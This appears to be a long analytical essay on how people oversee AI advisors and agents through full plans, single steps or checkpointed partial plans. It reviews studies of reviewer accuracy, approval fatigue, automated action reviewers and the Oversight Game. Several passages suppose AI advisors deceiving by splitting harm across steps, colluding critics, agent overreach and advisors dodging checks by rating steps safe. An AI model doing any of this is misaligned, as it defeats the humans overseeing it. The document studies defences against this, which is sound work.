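Researchers who test reviewers by planting flaws in long documents have mostly used scientific papers. Like plans, papers are long and technical, and their faults may depend on several distant passages. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews earlier controlled trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little. If people did equally badly with dangerous plans containing a single flaw, they would be near the 70% row of the screening table, where review barely changes the odds. Flaws may be easier to find in plans than in papers, since people usually look harder for danger when they are about to act, but that is a guess.

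Errors that nobody planted seem no easier to catch than planted ones. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three live experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of the agents.

AI critics find more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is discouraging for the farmer's village, because a harm that a plan leaves out is also an omission. Litvak did not test human reviewers on the same papers and did not count false alarms.

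*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted false objections, using papers free of planted errors. For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported were false. Among the leading systems, 30% of objections to mathematics were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to fifteen machine-learning papers, and 12 were false. That is 9% of the objections but almost one per paper, so reviewers who rejected any plan that drew an objection would reject many good ones. In *PRISM* (2026), the share of invented flaws ranged from about 4% to 16% depending on the system, and all of them were minor, so reviewers could give most of their attention to the most serious objections.

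*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But the AI's individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did.

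That overlap matters because the screening calculation depends on a second group of reviewers making different mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Litvak's pooled result is more encouraging because his systems' errors were only partly correlated. An organisation that wants several critics should probably choose AI systems built by different developers on different data, and include human reviewers.

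A critic that catches honest mistakes may still fail when somebody is trying to get past it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in some adversarial tests, and that rewording alone could change their scores. Yudkowsky raised the further possibility that a very capable AI critic might knowingly pass a dangerous plan in return for a share of the planner's gains, which these experiments don't test. The review can also fail in a simpler way, if the advisor learns what the critic overlooks.

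Critics judge work more accurately when they see more than the finished text. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an audit of AI-written research in which judgements based only on the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time. The audit used a balanced set of sound and faulty work, so guessing would have been right about half the time. When the working records were included, accuracy rose to 81.5%. For a plan, the matching records would be the advisor's data, its calculations and the drafts it rejected. The rejected drafts would be especially useful against selection, because reviewers who have seen fifty rejected versions of a risky saving will judge the fifty-first differently. But the advisor would have to keep honest records, and reviewers would have much more to read.

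## Whether people can recognise danger one step at a time

A school secretary is preparing a class trip with an AI advisor that gives her one instruction at a time. On Monday it tells her to put the pupils' medical notes in the trip folder so that the teachers know about allergies. On Thursday it tells her to share the folder with the parents, who keep asking for the timetable. She does both, and thirty families can now read about other children's epilepsy and medication.

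Each instruction had a good reason, and neither would have disclosed anything without the other. If she had shared the folder first, adding the notes would have disclosed them, so she can't protect the pupils by learning to spot one dangerous kind of instruction. On Thursday she has to remember what she put in the folder on Monday and ask who will now be able to see it.

The main weakness of judging one step at a time is that some instructions are dangerous only in combination. When the fortieth instruction of the payroll transfer arrives, the accountant has to consider it alongside the 39 earlier ones. Over the whole job, there are 780 pairs of instructions that might be dangerous together, and 9,880 groups of three. Someone reading the complete plan faces the same number of combinations but can search the document for every mention of the supplier's account, while the accountant has only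 her memory and any notes she kept. Even an advisor with approval-based training may give her a harmful pair by accident.

### Approving actions with and without their history

Hossain and colleagues had volunteers approve or refuse a software agent's proposed actions. They divide harmful proposals into *local* violations, which are visible in the proposed action itself, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, and *cumulative* violations, which are visible only to someone who connects the action with earlier steps.

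In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file with an ordinary name, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and allows the agent to send files, so the request looks fine. Its only problem is that the file contains the raw rows instead of summary totals.

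The volunteers, whom the researchers found through social media and did not pay, each used one of four displays, with 20 people per display.

- The plainest display gave a short description of the proposed action.
- Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- A fuller one also gave the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step in order of time.
- The last contained the same facts as the log, but arranged them around the consequence. Just above the decision buttons, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It linked this statement to the relevant entries in the log and left the volunteer to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

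The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and took up to twelve steps. Each group considered 120 harmful and 120 legitimate proposals.

| Display | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 | 110 | 57% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 | 108 | 68% | 23 seconds |
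| Restriction and log | 39 | 105 | 77% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 29 | 103 | 82% | 33 seconds |

With the short description, people approved more than half of the harmful proposals. In terms of the earlier screening calculation, their approval multiplied the odds that a proposal was legitimate by only about 1.7, compared with about 3.6 with the fullest display.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. People approved 27 fewer harmful proposals with the log than with the short description, and another 10 fewer when the same facts were arranged by consequence. The second reduction is uncertain. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate proposals as the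 displays grew fuller, so they may have rejected some of the harmful ones because they were more cautious in general.

The log was shown together with the user's restriction, which the two plainer displays left out, so the log's advantage over them doesn't measure the value of history alone. The school secretary already knows that medical notes are private, so a log might help her less than it helped the volunteers.

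The consequence display made no difference to harmful proposals where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, which are the ones that should most worry supporters of single steps. People approved 7 of 30 such proposals with the log and 7 of 30 with the display. These groups are small, but the researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain, and they suggest drawing it or setting it out step by step.

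The same researchers built a program to find the consequences automatically. It keeps a record of where the contents of each file may have come from. If L(z) is the set of original records that may be in file z, and someone makes a new file z′ from files z₁ to zₖ, the program assumes that

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it, whether or not anyone copied a particular record. A trip folder that has received the medical notes would keep that origin until Thursday, when the program would check it against the rule about who may read the notes. If part of the record is missing, the program returns "unknown" instead of "allowed".

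The program caught 69 of 80 scripted cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. This drop more directly measures what a judge loses by seeing each step alone, although the judge here is a program. Removing the user's restriction also reduced the number caught, to 30.

A software agent leaves a record that such a program can read, but a person who acts on advice often doesn't. If a technician pours two solutions into one bottle, there is no record of it unless the technician writes it down. An advisor could keep a history from the technician's reports and print it beside each new instruction, but the technician would then be judging the advice using a record the advisor wrote.

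### Rules made before the first step

The secretary could have prevented the disclosure without noticing the connection if she had decided in advance never to put medical notes in a folder that other people might use. That rule would have stopped her on Monday, before there was anything to connect. Firm rules made in advance therefore look like a good way to prevent harm spread over several steps, if people are willing to make them.

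Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people use such rules. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

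One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In the second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and leaving the other ten for the person to decide. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five of the actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

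| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all necessary actions under every design.

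The rules protected people so little because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the assistant asked and the person said yes. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreach action and no necessary one, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Leaving the decision until later was reasonable, because people wrote the rule without knowing what would come up that day.

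It is harder to explain why people in this group said yes so often. They answered questions only about categories they had marked "ask", and the people who had chosen "never" may have been the most cautious. But if every action that a "never" rule blocked is counted as a refusal, the group still approved 58%, well above the 40% among people who decided on every action individually. Perhaps people who have asked to be consulted feel protected by being asked. The experiment can't settle this, because the designs differed in several ways.

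The automated review had a different weakness. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the person, but people then approved nearly half.

Not all of those approvals were mistakes. When the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm the flight, at least 84% of each group agreed, and many may have liked the idea. Far fewer approved a public post announcing that they were travelling (21% of those judging every action). The day was also imaginary, so nobody risked their own money or messages. Participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, so an organisation can't judge which design protects its staff by how in control they feel.

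### Approval as a habit

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, whereas programmers who use coding agents may make hundreds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

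A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code with the agent. Partway through, a single permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the experiment was about approvals.

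People refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People refused only six commands that the reviewer would have allowed, so combining their refusals with its blocks would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. But each dangerous command was dangerous by itself. The testers would presumably have found it harder to spot a command that was harmful only when combined with an earlier one.

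The volunteers in the invoice study refused 45% of harmful proposals even with the plainest display, and Yan's participants refused 60% of overreach when they judged every action. Both groups had nothing to do but review, and harmful or unnecessary actions made up half of the proposals in one study and seven of 18 in the other. The testers were trying to program, and saw one dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones. Most people who follow an advisor are probably more like the testers, because they want to finish the task and the advice is usually sound.

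Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which it presents a plan for approval before starting. Users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. If the difference arises because people think harder about a plan than about a step, it favours complete plans. However, a programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong database or adds an unwanted feature, so the rejections don't show how many dangers people noticed. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people trusted flawed plans as much as sound ones.

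Habit may be weaker when people carry out the advice themselves, because they have a reason to ask whether a step is worth doing when it takes an afternoon. No one has measured whether the fall from 17% to 5% also happens over forty instructions that take several weeks.

People also give up future decisions permanently, because prompts often include an option not to ask again. Wang and colleagues point out that these choices only widen what an agent may do, since nothing later narrows the permissions. Each choice saves a little time, but together they can remove the review altogether. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

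With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent work and interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of the agent's turns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes the change partly to growing trust, but notes that the default setting required approval for every action, so some people may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

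Interrupting is a sensible way to supervise work if trouble shows in time to stop it. A programmer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can halt it. But the secretary would see nothing unusual on Thursday, and by the time a parent phoned, other parents would already have read the notes.

Developers have responded to the habit by automating approvals. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate reviewing agent for Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and almost no oversight. Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual users and small teams in August, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

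Automated reviewers also have trouble judging sequences of actions. In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for instance because of an earlier approval of a similar action. Seeing the history can help a reviewer tell where a file came from, but it can also lead the reviewer to mistake an old approval for permission to do something new.

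The company had hidden the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer saw only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When the developers added the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the reviewer did worse. A team following step-by-step advice could do the same by showing a colleague the original request and the steps taken so far, but not the advisor's reasons, and asking whether the next step makes sense.

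### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Supporters of single steps can reply that a person who rarely notices danger gets many chances to do so. If the chance of noticing at each step is q, and the steps are independent, the chance of noticing at least once in n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A reader who recognises the danger in only 10% of dangerous steps would still catch about 65% of plans with ten such steps (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Even at the tired testers' rate of 5%, a reader would catch about 40%.

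The result depends on the danger being visible at every step and on the reader having an independent chance of noticing it each time. Suppose that noticing it requires a fact about chemistry that one technician in ten knows. Those who know the fact notice the danger at the first step, and the others never do. The average chance of noticing it at each step is still 10%, but the chance over ten steps is also 10%, because anyone who misses it at the first step will miss it at every later one.

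| What the ten steps are like | Chance of noticing at least once |
|---|---|
| Each step shows the danger, with an independent 10% chance of noticing | 65% |
| Each step shows the danger, but only one reader in ten can recognise it | 10% |
| Only one step shows the danger, with a 10% chance of noticing | 10% |
| No single step shows the danger | Almost none |

The trip folder belongs in the last row. Judging each instruction more carefully, or checking it repeatedly, would not help the secretary if she still judged each one by itself. It would help her to ask something else at each step, such as who can now read everything in the folder.

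Checking many steps also makes false alarms more likely. If a person wrongly objects to 2% of harmless steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Someone who reads the whole plan also has many chances to object by mistake, but can often settle a doubt by reading on, while someone who has seen only the next step has to stop and ask.

The problem is worse when dangers are rare. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people object to half of the dangerous steps and 2% of the harmless ones. Over 10,000 steps, they will catch about five dangers and raise about 200 false alarms, so only about one objection in forty will be right. A manager who has investigated thirty objections and found nothing is unlikely to investigate the next one thoroughly.

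People can avoid the false alarms by objecting less readily. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 steps below 10%, they would have to object to no more than about one harmless step in 1,000. They would then let through more steps that look only slightly odd, and a harm spread over many steps may never look worse than that.

### A chess player with lying advisors

All of these calculations treat the advisor's steps as fixed. An advisor that wants to mislead can choose each step after seeing how the person responded to the last one. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong tried this with human advisors. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports a game in which a weak player, Alex, received advice on every move from three stronger players. One was honest and wanted Alex to win, while the other two wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew that some were lying, but not which.

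Alex played at roughly 800 to 900 on the American rating scale, and the advisors at roughly 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a computer program, which Zane, the honest advisor, estimated at 1200 to 1300. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 850 should score about 9% against one rated 1250. The four people discussed the moves by text for about two and a half hours, and Alex won.

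Alex focused on judging the moves rather than the advisors. Every move Alex chose had the support of at least one advisor, and Alex took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good. Alex recognised many good moves that would not otherwise have come to mind, and found comparing suggestions much easier than inventing a move.

Alex was much worse at telling who was honest, and afterwards gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being honest. That liar had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then ruin the game, but the computer played so badly that the game was decided before he could. He also made up a worry that Alex's queen might be trapped, but the danger turned out to be real, and his lie may have saved Alex from a losing mistake.

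People can't always recognise a dangerous advisor from the results of its earlier advice. An accountant who follows an AI advisor's payroll instructions one at a time has seen eighteen good ones when the nineteenth arrives. Those eighteen are evidence that the advisor understands payroll. But an advisor waiting until the nineteenth step to do harm would have given the same eighteen, so she can't use them to judge whether it plans to harm her.

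Suspicion also led Alex to reject good advice. Late in the game, Zane recommended giving up some of Alex's advantage to reach a simpler position that was easily won. Alex refused because it looked like a trick. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest advisor should avoid recommending moves that look suspicious, even when they are best. Such an advisor would be easier to trust, but it would be choosing its advice for the effect on the listener, as a dishonest advisor does.

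The second game had the opposite result. The player was new to chess and had some trouble with the notation, while the advisors were considerably stronger than those in the first game. Two of the three were again lying. On move 22, one of the liars urged the player to capture a rook. The honest advisor called this a horrible blunder, but time was running short, and the player took the rook and lost twelve moves later. Afterwards he was sure that the advisor who urged the capture was a liar. Because the gap in skill was so large, the honest advisor could not explain lines of play more than a move or two ahead and had to argue from general principles, which the liars could do just as persuasively.

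The wider gap, the clock, the notation or chance may have caused the loss. The *Deception Chess* organiser later acknowledged that only two games were ever played, and one win in two games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Chess also gives the person an advantage that the secretary lacked, because the board shows the combined effect of every earlier move.

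## Partial plans that are revised at checkpoints

An advisor can also give people a short plan, see how it goes and then write the next one. For the payroll transfer, it might begin with an outline: test the new supplier, move the records, then close the old system. It gives detailed instructions only for the first stage:

1. Copy ten employees' records to the new supplier.
2. Calculate a month's pay for them without sending any money.
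3. Compare the results with last month's payslips.

The advisor adds that this stage is meant to test whether the supplier calculates pay correctly. It also lists the results that would invalidate the plan, such as a record that will not copy or a difference in pay that nobody can explain. If one of these occurs, the company stops and reports it at once. Otherwise it reports after the third instruction, which is the **checkpoint**. The advisor then revises the outline if necessary and writes the next stage.

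Stating the purpose helps the accountant judge the instructions. For example, this stage involves no payments, so permission for the supplier to make them would not belong in it. The staff can check the list of invalidating results to know when to stop relying on the plan they approved. The laboratory team had no such list when its gel showed a smear.

### Choosing the plan horizon

Suppose a task has 12 actions, each with three possible results that call for different continuations. At every checkpoint the advisor writes a contingency plan for the next k actions, which contains (3ᵏ − 1) / 2 written actions by the earlier growth formula. The executor carries out k of them and asks again, so the task takes 12/k round trips. The table uses illustrative times of one minute to read each written action and 30 minutes for each round trip. It leaves out the time spent acting, which is the same for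 every k.

| Plan horizon | Written actions in each plan | Written actions in total | Round trips | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 372 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 204 minutes |
| 3 | 13 | 52 | 4 | 172 minutes |
| 4 | 40 | 120 | 3 | 210 minutes |
| 6 | 364 | 728 | 2 | 788 minutes |
| 12 | 265,720 | 265,720 | 1 | about 4,430 hours |

A horizon of 3 is quickest. Compared with a horizon of 1, it adds 40 minutes of reading but saves eight round trips, or four hours. Extending the horizon to 6 would save another hour of round trips but add more than 11 hours of reading.

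The best horizon depends on how many actions people could read in the time that one round trip takes.

| Actions people could read during one round trip | Quickest horizon |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | 1 |
| 2 to 14 | 2 |
| 14 to 68 | 3 |
| 68 to 608 | 4 |
| 608 to 264,992 | 6 |
| More than 264,992 | 12 |

If people take one minute to read each action, the complete plan is quickest only when a round trip takes more than about six months. If they read more carefully and take three minutes, the best horizon is shorter, because a horizon of 2 takes 252 minutes and a horizon of 3 takes 276. The best horizon gets longer as actions become more predictable, reaching 4 (135 minutes) with two possible results per action and 12 (42 minutes) with only one.

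The advisor can avoid most of the reading by leaving out the branches. It writes down the expected course to the end and asks the executor to come back after any surprise. Let q be the chance that an action has a surprising result. There are 11 actions after which a surprise would require a new plan, so the expected number of round trips is 1 + 11q. A surprise after action i means reading a new plan for the remaining 12 − i actions, and these remainders add up to 66. If surprises do not lengthen the task, the expected time in minutes is

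(12 + 66q) + 30(1 + 11q) = 42 + 396q.

If one action in ten has a surprising result, the task takes about 82 minutes this way, less than half the time of the best plan with branches. The advantage disappears once about a third of the actions have surprising results. If all three results are equally likely, two-thirds of the actions have surprising results and the task takes 306 minutes.

FF-Replan also worked this way, but here a person has to notice the unexpected results. Someone who misses one will carry on with instructions written for a different situation. This design saves the most time, but it also depends most on the list of results that would invalidate the plan.

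### Where to put the checkpoints

Some steps can do far more damage than others, so it makes more sense to put checkpoints just before the risky steps than to space them evenly. Risky steps are those that could cause serious harm, that people cannot undo, or that expose sensitive information, such as medical notes or passwords.

Let p be the chance that something is wrong with the step, s the chance that the people checking will notice, L the loss if they do not, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

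p × s × L > c.

For example, closing the old payroll system might cost the company £100,000 if the new one does not work. If there is a 1% chance of this and a check would catch the problem half the time, the check is worth £500. Copying ten records to the wrong folder might cost £200 to fix, so a check with the same odds is worth £1. If the records contain bank details, the loss could be much larger, and moving them back would not undo the disclosure.

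The company can also reduce L. Keeping the old system running for two months would let the company switch back if the new one fails, so a mistake would do much less damage. It could also group the instructions between two checkpoints so that the staff can reverse them all at once.

A checkpoint in the right stage can still come too late. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that approval prompts may arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. The manager who approves the closure of the old system has little choice if the company cancelled the system's licence a week earlier, so the checkpoint belongs before the cancellation.

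Some steps are harmful only in combination, so people at a checkpoint should also ask what the earlier steps have changed. For the payroll transfer, someone could list every account that can now make payments and every rule that still limits them. Zhu and Cai add that lasting permissions need conditions for renewal, because the reasons for granting them may no longer hold.

The advisor should not alone decide which steps are risky, since it could avoid a check by rating a step as safe. The company can decide beforehand that every payment, deletion and disclosure needs a checkpoint. But a rule that only requires asking for approval gives weak protection if people usually say yes, as they did in Yan's experiment.

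### Cocoa and Osprey

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a researcher and an AI edit and carry out a plan together in the document where the researcher keeps her project notes. She highlights a question, and the AI proposes several plans for exploring the research literature. She chooses one, edits its steps and assigns each step to the AI or to herself.

The AI stops whenever it reaches one of her steps. She can also make it pause after each of its own steps so she can correct the result before later steps use it, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list. If she changes a step so much that the rest of the plan no longer fits, Cocoa replaces the later steps.

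In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window to work on unfinished questions from their own projects. Both ran on the same AI model. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, people spent 34% of the session just inspecting the AI's output, compared with 54% with the chat, and a larger share correcting results. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans and reassigned 15.

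Most of the researchers gave nearly every step to the AI, some out of curiosity and some because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading and decisions about strategy. One often kept the last step because it involved the project's main innovation, and they did not trust the AI with that. A short trial may therefore underestimate how much of a plan people want to carry out themselves.

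Participants' preferred plan length varied with the work. They liked having a full plan for a literature review, but a few wanted one step at a time for brainstorming, because they could not tell what to do next until they had seen the last result. Feng and colleagues recommend matching the length of a plan to the task. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which the best horizon gets shorter as results become less predictable.

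The studies measured how well people thought they could steer, not whether they caught mistakes. The studies included no planted errors, and a bad literature search would have wasted little more than time. The 58 steps that nobody edited may have been good, or people may not have looked at them closely.

Osprey, a system developed at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025, *Osprey*), has been used where mistakes could be more serious. It runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Osprey writes a complete plan before it uses any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject each step. They can switch this review off, but a person must still approve every step that controls the machine. Osprey therefore combines a long plan horizon with checkpoints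 placed according to risk.

In the worked example, an operator asks how the height of the beam changes as certain magnets move closer together and apart again. Osprey looks up how far the magnets moved over the previous three days, writes a program to move them through that range in 30 positions each way, takes five measurements at every position and plots the results. Hellert and colleagues say an expert would normally need a couple of hours to prepare such a measurement.

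The operator approves the program that moves the magnets, not each of the roughly 60 movements it makes for every device. The value of this approval depends on whether the operator can understand the code. Osprey also sets fixed limits on what any program may do to the machine, which protects against some errors the operator misses.

Osprey can write a new plan after an error. If the operators have switched off plan review, they will still see the steps that control the machine but may not see how the rest of the plan has changed. The demonstration shows that this design can work on a running accelerator. It does not measure how often operators find a faulty step, or whether they find more faults when they review a full plan than when they review one step at a time.

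### Letting the AI decide when to ask

Checkpoints set in advance may miss a danger that appears between them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a system that learns where its own checkpoints should be. An already trained AI proposes an action in each situation, and a control layer added to it chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, and without knowing that choice, a person chooses whether to "trust" the AI or "oversee" it.

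| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person keeps or replaces the action, or shuts the AI down |

Overman and Bayati assume that the person can change the outcome only when the AI asks. They chose this rule to represent systems that people cannot practically interrupt, and to study what would make such a system ask voluntarily. An AI advisor has less power, because the person following its advice can always refuse. For an advisor, asking would mean marking an instruction for review before anyone carries it out.

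The main guarantee concerns an AI that stops asking in one situation and starts playing. It applies to *Markov potential games*, in which each side's expected total reward V divides into a shared part, Φ, and a private part, U, that the side's own choices cannot affect:

V(AI) = Φ + U(AI), where U(AI) depends only on the person's policy;

V(person) = Φ + U(person), where U(person) depends only on the AI's policy.

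When the AI switches from asking to playing, U(AI) stays the same, so any gain for the AI must come from a rise in Φ. The person gains the same rise in Φ, plus any change in U(person). The proof assumes that the switch never lowers U(person), meaning the person gets no private benefit from being asked. So if the switch does not make the AI worse off, it cannot make the person worse off.

That assumption can be wrong when an AI gives advice. The accountant learns how the new system works by being asked about each stage of the payroll transfer, and she would lose that chance to learn if the questions stopped.

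Designers can meet both conditions by giving the AI and the person the same reward. In Overman and Bayati's version, both lose a large amount for every unsafe action, a small amount each time the AI asks, and another small amount each time the person oversees. If any pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, at least one such pair does so with the least possible oversight. In that pair, neither side could reduce the shared loss by changing only its own policy while keeping the pair safe.

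The result does not show that the two sides will find this pair. Asking is a burden on the AI and overseeing is a burden on the person, and neither changes anything unless the other side does its part. So "always play" and "always trust" are also stable together, however dangerous the actions are. An organisation that adopts this design would need to start with frequent questions and checks, and reduce them only as it learns which are unnecessary.

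The two sides did find a safe pair in a simulated world of 120 squares. The researchers trained an AI to reach a goal and then put lava across its route in three places. When the AI asked and the simulated person oversaw, the program made a random move that avoided the lava. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. At first about 15% of the recorded actions were unsafe, but within 2,500 rounds of training none were. By the end, each side intervened in about 28% of cases, and the AI still reached the goal.

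The simulated person knew nothing about the best route but always recognised lava, and the reward depended on a list of the unsafe actions in each situation. For a payroll plan or a new drug, nobody has a complete list, and people may not recognise the danger. A second experiment used realistic tasks with email, payments and smart locks, but a language model played the person there too.

The guarantee also weakens when the AI's rewards differ slightly from the person's. If each differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a change that increases the AI's total reward can reduce the person's by up to 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 40 points, nearly as much as the penalty for entering lava. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the theorem does not rule out large ones.

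### Whether the mixture keeps both benefits

People can miss a danger in a mixed design even when they judge the purpose from the outline and the details from each stage, as supporters of these designs hope they can. The payroll outline might list "connect the new supplier" and "simplify approvals", which both sound reasonable. The two instructions that are dangerous together appear only in the details of different stages.

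The table shows how many of the 780 pairs of instructions in a forty-instruction plan appear in the same stage if all stages are equally long.

| Instructions in each stage | Pairs that appear together | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 60 | 8% |
| 10 | 180 | 23% |
| 20 | 380 | 49% |
| 40 | 780 | 100% |

Even splitting a plan into two halves separates about half of the pairs. Horizons of three or four instructions, which did well in the time calculation, separate more than nine in ten. In this respect, a short plan with checkpoints is much closer to step-by-step advice than to a complete plan. People can recover some of the lost benefit by reading each new stage beside a record of what the earlier stages changed, but the calculation did not include the time this takes. Somebody other than the advisor should keep the record, so that the advisor cannot leave out an inconvenient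 step.

People who approve only a plan's outline can miss flaws within its steps. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the currency exchange plan failed because it put two exchanges into one step, a flaw that no outline would have shown.

There is little evidence about how well people manage both kinds of review over a long task. Magentic-UI, a research prototype for browsing the web and writing code, lets people edit the plan beforehand and approve risky actions later. Zhu and Cai note that its developers tested it with benchmarks, simulated users, interviews and targeted safety tests. They think those tests do not show that people who must approve many actions can keep supervising effectively over long periods or under a heavy workload.

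### When the plan drifts from what people approved

Each revision can also move the plan further from the one that people first approved. The original payroll plan might keep the old system running for two months after the transfer. At the next checkpoint the tests have gone well, so the advisor cuts this to one month. When the old system's licence comes up for renewal, the advisor proposes two weeks. Then staff complain about entering everything twice, and the advisor suggests closing the old system on the day of the transfer. Each change is small and has a reason, but the managers would have rejected the last version if they had seen it at the start.

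Small changes add up. If every revision leaves 90% of the remaining instructions unchanged, after seven revisions only about 48% of the instructions still to come are ones people originally approved (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

People can catch drift more easily if the advisor keeps the original plan and shows each new version beside it, as well as beside the previous version. Cocoa replaces outdated steps when it revises a plan, and some participants wanted to keep them for reference. Feng and colleagues suggest letting users save alternative versions of a plan and return to them. They suggest this to support exploration, but saved versions would also make drift visible.

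*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter remedy for irreversible actions by software, such as publishing an article. An approval normally sits in a log or a chat message, and nothing stops the software from changing the article afterwards and publishing the new version. In the proposed design, the approval record includes a digital fingerprint of the exact item the person approved. It also records the evidence they saw and the version of the rules in force.

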